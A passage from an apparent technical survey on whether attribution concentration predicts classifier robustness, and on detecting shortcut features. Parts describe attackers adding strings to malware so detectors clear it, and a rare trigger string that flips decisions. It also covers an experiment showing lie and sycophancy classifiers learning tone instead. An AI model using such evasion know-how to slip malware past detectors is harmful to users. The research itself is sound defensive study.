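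The plain gradient did much worse. In a linear classifier, it is the same for every app, so its evenness can't vary with robustness. For the curved SVM, the correlation was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract. On Tesseract, apps with more even gradients tended to be less robust, but integrated gradients gave a correlation of 0.88 for the same classifier, so changing only the attribution method can reverse the result.

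### Why some apps are harder to disguise

An auditor who wants to judge robustness without simulating attacks has only the original apps, in which absent features have no attribution. The evenness scores therefore leave out every feature that this attacker can change.

Adding the k most useful strings lowers a linear classifier's score by nearly the same amount for every app, except for apps that already contain some of them, so most of the difference in robustness between two apps must come from their scores before the attack. The four correlations for linear classifiers therefore mainly show that apps with more even attributions start further from the decision boundary. They can't show that uneven weights make a decision fragile, because the weights are the same for every app.

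Melis and colleagues also report how many features an attacker had to add to each of the FakeInstaller and Plankton apps before the classifier labeled it harmless.

| App and classifier | E₁ | E₂ | Largest share | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller, limited weights | 0.73 | 0.66 | 3.5% | 31 |
| Plankton, limited weights | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.9% | 39 |
| Plankton, curved boundary | 0.61 | 0.26 | 1.9% | 31 |

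They conclude that more even attributions go with more additions. But for the SVM with limited weights, the Plankton app needs more additions even though its attributions are less even. This is probably because evenness is measured relative to the number of features counted. The published figures are consistent only if that number was about 43 for the FakeInstaller app and 204 for the Plankton app, rather than the 1,000 given in the paper, presumably because absent features weren't counted. The Plankton app spreads its attribution slightly less evenly but over far more features, so each has a smaller share. Ranking by the largest share puts these two apps in the right order, but two apps are too few to show which score is better.

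Choosing a detector requires comparing classifiers rather than apps, so Melis and colleagues also compared each classifier's average evenness with its average detection rate after 1 to 50 additions. They again found a positive relation for integrated gradients and Gradient*Input. The SVM with limited weights withstood more than 20 additions on average, but its detection rate on unaltered apps was slightly lower. However, the comparison included only five types of classifier, and the most robust was the one designed to have even weights. Its training also changed the size of its weights and its scores, so evenness may not be the only reason for its robustness.

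Melis and colleagues limit their conclusion to sparse changes in features that are either present or absent. They suggest that other kinds of features and attacks may require a different measure.

### Training against dense changes

The relation is reversed for dense changes. In work first posted in 2018, Chalasani and colleagues trained models on examples that an opponent had altered to increase the loss, with each feature allowed to move by up to ε. They then compared the Gini index of these models' attributions with that of ordinary models. A higher Gini index means that the attributions are more concentrated.

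They also trained models on unaltered examples with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, a common way to make weights sparse. The last two columns of the table show how much each kind of training raised the index, as calculated from integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost by training against changes | Rise in Gini index, training against changes | Rise in Gini index, weight penalty |
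|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.8 points | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Images of clothing | 4.7 points | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| Small photographs | 0.6 points | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mushrooms (tabular) | 2.5 points | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spam (tabular) | 0.9 points | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Chalasani and colleagues explain the effect mathematically for models with a single layer, such as logistic regression. As the previous section explained, the most harmful dense change moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight therefore lets the change move the score by another ε, and a feature has to be informative enough to make up for this. The researchers define a feature's strength as the average of its value times the label, written as +1 or −1, after shifting the feature so that its averages in the two classes are equally far from zero. If a group of features is independent of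 the rest within each class and its weighted average strength is less than ε, training shrinks the group's weights on average.

If ε is 0.1, a feature that averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other has a strength of only 0.05. The opponent can more than cancel the difference between the classes, so training pushes the feature's weight towards zero. A feature that averages 0.5 and −0.5 is still useful after the opponent's worst change. In a single-layer model, integrated gradients are proportional to each weight times the feature's distance from the baseline, so sparse weights lead to sparse attributions.

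This theory doesn't cover the image networks, and the weight penalty hardly affected their attributions. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation that applies to deep networks. Training against small changes to every pixel acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients with respect to the pixels, which pushes many of those gradients towards zero whether or not the network's weights are sparse.

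A sparser map can omit features that distinguish the classes. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) tested similar training on artificial images whose distinguishing features were known. The maps highlighted fewer irrelevant features but also missed more of the relevant ones. Either the network had stopped using the missed features, or the maps left out some that it still used.

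Melis and colleagues found that attributions were more even when decisions withstood sparse changes, while Chalasani and colleagues found that attributions were more concentrated after training against dense changes. The results are compatible because, in a linear classifier, training against dense changes penalises every weight, while training against sparse changes penalises the largest. Neither study tested the same models against both kinds of change. Chalasani and colleagues compared concentration and accuracy on unaltered data, so their experiments don't show whether the models with more concentrated attributions would fail if someone drastically altered a few pixels.

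### Standard and robust versions of CLIP

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) compares the image-caption model CLIP with four versions further trained against dense changes. During this training, each pixel value (from 0 to 255) could change by up to 2 in two of the versions and by up to 4 in the other two.

Bok and colleagues study how to interpret brain scans. CLIP represents a picture as a list of numbers, and a decoder tries to predict that list from the brain activity of a person looking at the picture. To make attribution maps, they covered one patch of the picture at a time and measured how much worse the picture then matched the decoder's prediction. The table shows averages over 982 pictures, with ranges across four people and, in the last column, the four robust versions.

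| | Standard CLIP | Robust versions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy as a fraction of its maximum | 0.991 | 0.986–0.990 |
| Gini index | 0.232–0.235 | 0.232–0.277 |

The robust versions were at most slightly more concentrated. On a map with 10,000 positions, entropies of 0.991 and 0.986 of the maximum correspond to effective numbers of about 9,200 and 8,800, so both maps are nearly uniform. The method may have hidden larger differences, because each map combines results for patches between 3 and 65 pixels wide, and the wide patches spread attribution over everything near an important detail.

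When Bok and colleagues reduced the maps to coarser grids, the robust versions' maps became clearly more concentrated, while standard CLIP's changed little. On average, less than a tenth of the pixels in the top 1% for either standard CLIP or a robust version were in the top 1% for both. Two models can therefore have almost the same overall concentration and rely on different parts of a picture.

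This is only weak evidence about classifiers. The attributions explain how well a picture matches a brain scan, not which class a model chooses, and each version of CLIP had its own decoder. Bok and colleagues also didn't measure how well the matches held up when the pictures were altered.

### Masking the most important pixels

Concentration can also differ between inputs to the same classifier. Raj, Jha and Jha proposed using this difference to detect images that an attacker has altered (*Causal Neighborhood Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They calculated integrated gradients for each image, masked the pixels with the highest attributions, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

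| Photographs | Class changed after masking the top 0.4% of pixels |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 33% |
| Small changes to many pixels | 71–97% |
| A visible patch added | 98–99.7% |

They conclude that the altered images depend on a few pixels with high attributions. This is convincing for the patches because most of the masked pixels lay inside the patch. Masking them removed much of what had caused the wrong answer.

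There is another possible explanation for the small changes. An attack that makes the smallest change needed leaves the image close to the decision boundary, where almost any further change could reverse the decision. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help distinguish the two explanations, but Raj and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results also don't show that concentration made the original images vulnerable, since the attack may have produced the concentration.

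### Confident predictions that fail when data are missing

In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) looked for predictions that a model makes with at least 90% confidence but that depend on data it might lose. They used seven tabular datasets and nine types of model, including logistic regression, combinations of decision trees, and neural networks.

1. Replace one column at a time with a neutral value, such as its average in the training data, and measure how far the margin falls. The margin is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, on a logarithmic scale.

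2. Replace several columns together, starting with those that lowered the margin most. Record how many it takes to change the prediction and how quickly the margin shrinks.

3. Move columns only part of the way towards the neutral value, and record the smallest move that changes the prediction.

4. Combine the number of columns, the loss of margin and the smallest move into one fragility score, with equal weights.

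They call the resulting record a certificate, but it describes only what happened under the changes they tried and does not prove robustness.

To test the score, they altered the same inputs in other ways, by masking columns at random, dropping parts of them and adding noise. They called a confident prediction brittle if any of these alterations changed the predicted class or cut the margin by at least half. The fragility score identified brittle predictions with an AUC of 0.915.

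The paper emphasises that this is 0.405 above the best alternative, but the alternatives were only measures of the model's confidence. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.510, barely better than chance. Another, the probability of the predicted class, had an AUROC of 0.434 when higher confidence was treated as a sign of brittleness. Treating lower confidence as the sign instead would have given 0.566, which is higher than 0.510.

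A separate comparison includes attributions and is more informative.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Combined fragility score | 0.914 |
| Concentration of Shapley values | 0.718 |
| Removal in order of permutation importance | 0.691 |
| Largest fall in margin from replacing one column | 0.662 |
| Removal in random order | 0.504 |

The Shapley score ranks predictions by how much attribution falls on the most influential columns, so it tests concentration directly. Its AUROC of 0.718 means concentration helps to find brittle predictions, although the score ranks a brittle and a non-brittle prediction in the wrong order about 28% of the time. The combined score's AUROC is 0.196 higher, a lead less than half of 0.405. These figures may not be exact, because the score for loss of margin alone has an AUROC of 0.756 in this comparison but 0.590 in the main results, and Cenacchi and colleagues don't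 explain the difference.

The test also favours Cenacchi and colleagues' method, because the fragility score and the definition of brittleness both involve weakening columns and checking whether the prediction changes or the margin collapses. They acknowledge this similarity but point out that the score never uses the particular random changes that define a brittle prediction. Still, one stress test is likely to predict the result of a similar one better than an attribution can.

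They therefore tried a more natural test, using fields that were missing or marked as unknown in the original data. The fragility score reached 0.827 and the Shapley score 0.696, so the lead shrank to 0.131. They still replaced the affected fields by the same rule that the fragility score uses, so a log of real data failures would be a more independent test.

In a smaller run on three datasets, they evaluated the parts of the fragility score separately. The number of columns needed to change the prediction had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.720 for the smallest partial move and 0.640 for loss of margin. So if an auditor can run the model, removing several columns together seems more useful than inferring fragility from attributions alone.

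Their results also show that equally accurate models can differ in fragility. On a forest cover dataset, LightGBM and extra trees, two methods that combine decision trees, both predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.998. As columns were removed, LightGBM lost an average of 18% of its margin and extra trees lost 71%.

### Errors in unimportant columns

Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, found that errors in columns with little importance can still matter during training, so these columns may also need an auditor's attention.

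The main dataset describes 12,330 visits to an online shop, and the task is to predict which visits end in a purchase. In a random forest, the most important column measured the value of the pages viewed and had an importance of 0.383. The next most important column had an importance of 0.088.

Maurino introduced errors into the training data, including noise and outliers in individual columns, and retrained 14 types of model with up to 80% of the values corrupted. The test data stayed clean. Maurino measured performance by F1, which combines recall with the share of predicted purchases that were actual purchases. Only 44 of the 728 combinations of error, column and model had a statistically significant effect on F1 that averaged more than 5% of the original score.

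Thirty-four of those 44 involved a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts its weights a few examples at a time. Some of the columns involved had low importance in the random forest. When Maurino put outliers into the column for time spent on administrative pages, the SGD classifier's F1 rose sharply, stayed high until 60% of the values were corrupted, and then collapsed.

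In 40 of the 44 cases, the errors improved the average score. Only 15.5% of visits ended in a purchase, and Maurino suggests that the outliers may have made this rare class easier to separate, but hasn't tested this. Results were similar on a second dataset of 1,000 credit records, where 77 of 980 combinations had a significant effect. Of these effects, 47 occurred with the SGD classifier, and 86% were improvements.

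These experiments don't measure how easily changing an input alters a trained classifier's decision. The importance scores came from the random forest, so a column that was unimportant to the forest may have been important to the SGD classifier. The results still give an auditor a reason to check the quality of every column before retraining, including columns that another model hardly uses.

### Comparing inputs and comparing models

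A correlation across inputs can help an auditor decide which of a classifier's decisions to examine first, but it doesn't show that a classifier with more even attributions would be safer. Among the apps of Melis and colleagues, both evenness and robustness may depend on the app's initial malware score. Comparing apps with similar initial scores would reduce this problem.

A correlation across models is closer to what a developer needs when choosing between classifiers, but models that differ in concentration usually differ in other ways too, such as accuracy, training method or margin size. Chalasani and colleagues changed the training deliberately, so their results are good evidence that training against dense changes causes concentration, but not that concentration causes robustness, since the training could produce both.

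In a better experiment, researchers would train many versions of one type of classifier with different limits on the largest weight, and keep those with similar accuracy and margins on unaltered inputs. They would then measure concentration in each one and test it against sparse and dense changes to the input. If concentration matters for the reason the linear theory gives, the more concentrated versions should do worse against sparse changes but not necessarily against dense ones.

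The same experiment could test mutual information, but the results would probably differ from those for gradients. Mutual information can assign shares to correlated features that the classifier never uses, which may make the classifier's dependence look more even than it is. It can also give a low score to a rare string, even if adding that string to any malicious app would make the detector accept the app.

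Researchers would need pointwise mutual information to repeat the comparisons between individual apps or predictions. They could use ordinary mutual information to compare classifiers, but until someone does, the evidence that concentrated mutual information predicts fragility is only indirect.

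## Finding a dependence that nobody suspected

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. The address play.google.com was a shortcut for Arp and colleagues' malware detector. They could find it because each of the detector's features is a string with its own weight.

An auditor can calculate a feature's mutual information with the output only after someone has named the feature and recorded its value for each input. In a table, each column is already a named feature with recorded values. But a classifier of images or text may depend on a shortcut that nobody has recorded, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a blurred background or the language of a passage.

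Scoring individual pixels instead can miss such a shortcut. Suppose a classifier flags exactly those images that contain a certain logo. The images are 224 by 224 pixels. Half of them contain the logo, which is 20 by 20 pixels, has a colour found nowhere else, and appears at a random position. The logo's presence has 1 bit of mutual information with the output, but no single pixel has more than about 0.005 bits. The pixels' Shapley shares still add up to 1 bit, but they are spread over some 50,000 pixels, so the classifier seems to use a wide range of evidence although it depends only on whether the logo is present.

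### Two features that always coincide

Listing the right candidate features may still not be enough to find the dependence. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to distinguish code from prose, but all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A table that counts outputs by language has the same numbers as one that counts them by type of text. Mutual information depends only on those numbers, so both features have the same score. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. Conditional mutual information doesn't help either, because it is zero for both features, as it was for the malware detector's two identical columns.

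Only passages that separate the two features can show whether the classifier has learned to recognise Spanish. The table gives the mutual information with the output, in bits, for three sets of passages, each half Spanish and half English.

| Passages | Language | Code or prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code and English prose only | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but 1% are Spanish prose or English code | 1 | 0.919 |
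| All four combinations equally often | 1 | 0 |

In a sample of 1,000 passages, only ten produce the difference in the second row. An auditor who can run the classifier could instead translate passages and see whether the output changes. This tests directly whether the classifier uses language, but the auditor would first have to suspect that it does.

### Predicting which feature a classifier follows

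In a 2026 experiment, researchers using an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied 37 text features that could coincide in this way, including language, tone, lying and the presence of a random string. They used the following procedure for each pair of features.

1. Generate passages with all four combinations of the two features, mostly by asking a language model to write them. Both classes cover the same topics.

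2. Train a classifier on two of the combinations, in which the features coincide, such as Spanish code and English prose.

3. Test it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code, and measure how strongly it follows each feature.

The researchers could build 663 pairs. They trained on each pair in both directions, for example also on English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests. They trained the classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two main ways. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. A probe is a linear classifier trained on the unchanged model's internal activity, averaged over the passage.

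They then gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The margin is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A instead of B on the two test combinations. The strengths work like chess ratings. To check them, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the result for the missing pair. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The strengths accounted for 74% of the variation in the margins for fine-tuning and 85% for probes.

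Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. So if the lies in a lie detector's training data also share a tone or format, the detector will probably learn that instead. One classifier trained on passages where tone and lying coincided still classified by tone when every sentence of a passage was an outrageous falsehood. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning made harmfulness a much stronger feature but strengthened lying and sycophancy less.

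A feature's strength also depends on the training method. The feature rankings for fine-tuning and probes had a correlation of only 0.63. For probes, a feature's strength mostly reflected how far it moved the model's average internal activity, but this explained much less of its strength in fine-tuning. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually helped a fine-tuned classifier learn it, but had little effect on probes.

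A single number per feature can't capture everything that affects what a classifier learns. Fine-tuned classifiers learned mood when happy passages were confident and sad ones hesitant, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

The researchers also tried to correct the classifiers by adding a third combination to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature. The classifiers then handled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. This correction consistently failed when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved behaviours such as lying.

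AI systems did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main concern is the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. The researchers estimate an approximately 80% chance that the overall story is correct, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. Perfect coincidence is an extreme case, and real training data often contain some exceptions.

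### Testing attributions on planted shortcuts

On ordinary data, nobody knows for certain which features a network uses, so researchers can't check whether an attribution is correct. A popular substitute is remove-and-retrain, in which researchers delete the pixels with the highest attributions, train a new model and treat a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good attribution method. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that this can mislead. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, but one way of blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Maps that highlight compact blobs seem to score better. On bird photographs, deleting half of each image as one random rectangle reduced accuracy to 28%, while deleting the same number of scattered pixels reduced it only to 71%.

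Planting a shortcut in the data lets researchers know in advance which feature an accurate model relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so the birds no longer predicted anything. They then altered every image in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change in brightness. A model that classifies these images accurately must rely on the alteration. With the original labels, it might have relied on the bird instead.

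Of 100 models, 70 classified more than 95% of test images correctly. For these models, the five attribution methods should have placed nearly all of the attribution on the region that the alteration affects, but none did so consistently. When that region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, placed 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the decision.

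Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other, so only the articles predicted the label. The network was over 97% accurate. Its attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions, put an average of 10.3% on the articles over 11 training runs, compared with the articles' 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try an explanation method on a model that is certain to use a known feature.

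*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with a method that traces predictions back to features of the training images. The paper added a coloured patch to varying shares of the training images of dogs, from 0% to 100%, and the share of attribution on the patch rose as the patch became more common.

### Measuring a shortcut once someone has named it

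If the auditor can name the suspected feature and change it alone, measuring the dependence is much easier. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, compares pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, such as the colour of a wall. The name stands for decomposition of evidence, contradiction and fragility. The method starts both images from the same uninformative state, reveals them gradually and records the difference between the model's scores at each stage. It then sorts these differences into three parts:

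- Evidence has the same direction as the difference between the complete images.
- Contradiction has the opposite direction.
- Fragility is any response along the way when the complete images get almost the same score.

The three parts add up to the total size of the response. In one test, networks learned to recognise shapes in scenes where wall colour agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time. Lei You then reversed this relation and measured how much accuracy each of 52 saved versions of the networks lost. The drop in accuracy correlated at 0.936 with the evidence for wall colour minus the evidence for shape.

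A larger audit covered 72 image classifiers and photographs with swapped backgrounds. In 96.4% of cases with nearly equal total responses, the largest of the three parts matched a behaviour that the model showed, compared with 35.0% for the total alone. That baseline is weak, since the total gives no basis for choosing among three behaviours. The plain difference between the two complete images was better than the evidence score at finding predictions that depended on the background, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.930. This comparison favours the plain difference, because the test defined dependence by what happened when the background changed. Still, someone who has already named the feature and made the paired images may not need a more elaborate score.

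### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case where the auditor has not been told about the shortcut. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes made the model predict the associated class more than 85% of the time. In a normal model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

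They compared attribution maps using a visual similarity measure on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. If a model relies on the tag, its ideal map highlights only the tag. These are the results for hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
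| Normal model on tagged images, with the same map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the shortcut model uses it. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so the maps also tend to highlight a tag that the model ignores. For dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71).

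The third row represents an auditor who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. By their own scale, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the methods. An auditor would rarely have a normal model for comparison, however, and differences between maps of untagged images can't reveal the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

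They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants learned of possible shortcuts in advance. The table gives the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
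| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of chosen concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but the only people who rejected the classifier were those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, so someone has to name the concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, contrary to the general conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

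### Asking language models for candidates

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to suggest the candidates. The model read training texts without their labels and described recurring surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. An auditor can run that code on every input to get a column of true/false values, whose mutual information with the classifier's output is easy to estimate.

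Their method keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving their meaning, and the method measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 still had the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried the procedure on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns, including negation and a large overlap in words. BERT, an older language model, used nine of them, but RoBERTa, a related model, used only six. The odds of a contradiction label were about ten times as high when one of the patterns was present, yet neither model used that pattern. On two collections of film reviews, they tested 13 patterns and found that the classifier used none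 as a shortcut. They expected this, since the task is about words that express an opinion.

In a dataset of online comments, people had labeled eight identity groups. Without access to those labels, the method found patterns that covered six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". The ten single words most strongly associated with toxic comments were all insults and covered none of the groups. The method can't find a topic or style that nobody can express as a pattern. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern, and because the method often removes several patterns together, the measured effect may be larger than the contribution of any one of them.

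*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) locates the moments in a recording that most affect the classifier's decision and silences the rest. Six audio models describe what remains. A language model then looks for recurring descriptions and keeps a concept if at least three of the audio models agree on it.

They planted five possible shortcuts by choosing training clips in which the target sound occurred with another sound. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for all other sounds.

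| Target and planted sound | Planted sound present | Planted sound absent | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut and the fifth hadn't. The method clearly identified the shortcut in three of those four and did not falsely flag the clock. The description "continuous sound" was too vague to identify wind, although an auditor could listen to the clips. Some descriptions were wrong, such as "explosion" for applause. The test covered only five classifiers, and a person still has to decide which concepts are suspicious.

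### Searching the network's own features

Candidates can also come from the network itself. An older approach, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), groups many attribution maps by similarity so that a person can look for unexpected strategies. Sparse autoencoders, which Fomin used on malicious prompts, give an auditor a long list of internal features that nobody had to name first. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones.

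*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this by planting unusual combinations, such as Croatian text with emoticons, in 0.1% to 1% of 10,000 texts. Pairs of internal features that often occurred together revealed the combinations. A language model that read the texts in batches of 1,000 generally found each combination in at least one batch, but it did not do so reliably.

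The auditor then has to separate shortcuts from legitimate features. Fomin retrained the classifier with each dataset left out in turn and divided each feature's new weight by its original weight. If the lowest of these ratios was far below 1 or negative, the feature's usefulness depended on a particular dataset, so Fomin counted it as a shortcut. This method finds shortcuts that nobody has named, but only those tied to a source that the auditor has recorded. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search in image models by looking for concepts that a model relies on to identify a class but that rarely accompany that class in unbiased data, which requires some knowledge of what unbiased data look like.

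An internal feature's name can also be wrong. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes trained to recognise a concept were often accurate while relying heavily on properties that merely accompany it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found a related problem in sparse autoencoders, which mixed features that were correlated in the data in simulations where the true features were known. An internal feature may therefore combine a shortcut with the property that the classifier is supposed to use, and its mutual information with the output can't show which of the two the output depends on.

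## What attribution can and cannot guarantee about robustness

An attribution describes how a classifier behaves on the data an auditor has collected, but a robustness guarantee has to cover inputs that differ from those data. Conditional mutual information does give a guarantee for one kind of change, which is replacing one feature with a random draw from its distribution given the other features.

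### A bound on redrawing one feature

For a deterministic classifier with classes 0 and 1, let p be the probability that it returns 1 when the features other than Xᵢ are fixed at their values in some input and Xᵢ is drawn from its distribution conditional on those values.

1. The original value of Xᵢ and the redrawn one are independent draws from the same distribution. The two outputs therefore differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

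2. Knowing only the other features leaves h(p) bits of uncertainty about the output, where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Knowing Xᵢ as well leaves none. The conditional mutual information is therefore the average of h(p) over all inputs.

3. For every p, h(p) ≥ 4p(1 − p), so 2p(1 − p) is at most half of h(p). Averaging over inputs gives

   chance that the decision changes ≤ ½ × I(Xᵢ;Ŷ|X₋ᵢ)

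   where X₋ᵢ stands for all the other features.

The inequality in step 3 holds because the gap h(p) − 4p(1 − p) is never negative. Between about p = 0.24 and p = 0.76, the gap is convex, with a minimum of zero at p = ½. On each side of that range it is concave, and it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and nonnegative where it meets the convex range, so it is nonnegative there too.

In a majority vote on three fair bits, redrawing one bit has no effect when the other two agree, which happens half of the time. When they disagree, p = ½ and h(p) = 1. The conditional mutual information is therefore 0.5 bits, and the chance that the outcome changes is ½ × ½ = 0.25, the maximum that the bound allows. For lifting ability in the moving company, conditional mutual information of 0.722 bits gives a limit of 0.361, and the true chance is 0.32. The QII of lifting ability is 0.5, which exceeds the limit because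 QII redraws the feature without regard to gender, so the bound doesn't apply.

There is also a bound in the other direction. Since h(p) ≤ 2√(p(1 − p)), redrawing a feature with a conditional score of I bits changes the decision with probability at least I²/2, which is 0.26 for lifting ability. A high conditional score therefore means that realistic changes to the feature alone often alter the decision.

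Both limits hold only for the true score. When the auditor conditions on many features, an estimate made by counting can drop to about zero even though the true score is higher, so half of that estimate is not a guaranteed limit.

### Average inputs and worst inputs

The bound limits an average over inputs. If the average chance of a change is at most 1%, up to 2% of inputs could still have a chance of 50% or more, and an attacker can look for them. An attacker also chooses the new value instead of drawing it at random.

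The scores of single features also do not limit the effect of changing several together. Suppose two columns are identical and a detector returns their shared value. Each column has a conditional score of zero, but redrawing both together changes the decision half of the time. The bound does hold for a group treated as one feature, but 1,000 features form 166 million groups of three, each with its own score.

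The score is also zero for a column that has an identical copy in the data, even if the detector uses only that column, gives it a large weight and ignores the copy. An attacker can then reverse every decision by editing that column alone.

Attribution can also miss a classifier's dependence on values that never occur in the data. If a debugging flag is 0 in every app the auditor has, its entropy is zero and so are all its information scores, even if the classifier clears any app in which the flag is 1. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a more general result for methods that fill in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Such methods give identical attributions to two models that agree on all realistic inputs, however much the models differ elsewhere. Filling in features without regard to the known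 ones can expose some of these differences, because it creates unusual combinations. But it still draws each feature's value from the data, so it would never set the debugging flag to 1.

### A rare trigger

A feature can be in the data, have a decisive effect and still get a tiny score. Suppose one app in 1,000 contains a certain string, and the detector clears every app that contains it. The detector flags half of the other apps, using features that are independent of the string.

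| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between string and output | 0.0010 bits |
| Conditional mutual information, given all other features | 0.0057 bits |
| Limit on the chance of a change when the string is redrawn | 0.0029 |
| Actual chance of a change when the string is redrawn | 0.0010 |
| Chance of a change when an attacker adds the string to a flagged app | 1 |

All five figures are correct. The first four are small because random redrawing rarely adds the string. Only the last matters to a malware author, who needs to learn about the string just once.

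In practice, the auditor might not even observe the 0.0010 bits, because a random sample of 1,000 apps has a 37% chance of not containing the trigger string. If the string does appear, its score is still below the 0.0028 bits that a yes/no feature needs to pass a significance test at the 5% level with that many samples. Removing features that fail such a test is sensible when measuring concentration, but it would also remove the trigger.

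A direct test easily finds a trigger that is a single string. The auditor takes one flagged app, adds each candidate string in turn, and checks whether the detector still flags the app. Testing a million strings requires a million evaluations. If the trigger were a pair of strings, the same test would require about 500 billion, and with longer combinations there would soon be too many to test.

### Impossibility theorems

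In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some popular attributions can fail even at a modest task. The task is to infer from a feature's attribution whether, for example, the output rises or stays flat when that feature's value in a given input changes slightly. Their main theorem has four premises.

- **The attributions are complete.** They add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a baseline, which may be a set of inputs or a single one.
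- **They are linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.
- **The feature can vary.** It can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes some values beyond the small range in question.
- **The type of model is flexible enough.** It includes models that behave in any chosen way within the small range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this.

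Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output is rising or flat. If the rule correctly identifies every rising model with probability at least s, there are flat models that it correctly identifies with probability at most 1 − s. Guessing "rising" with probability s, without looking at the model, would do as well.

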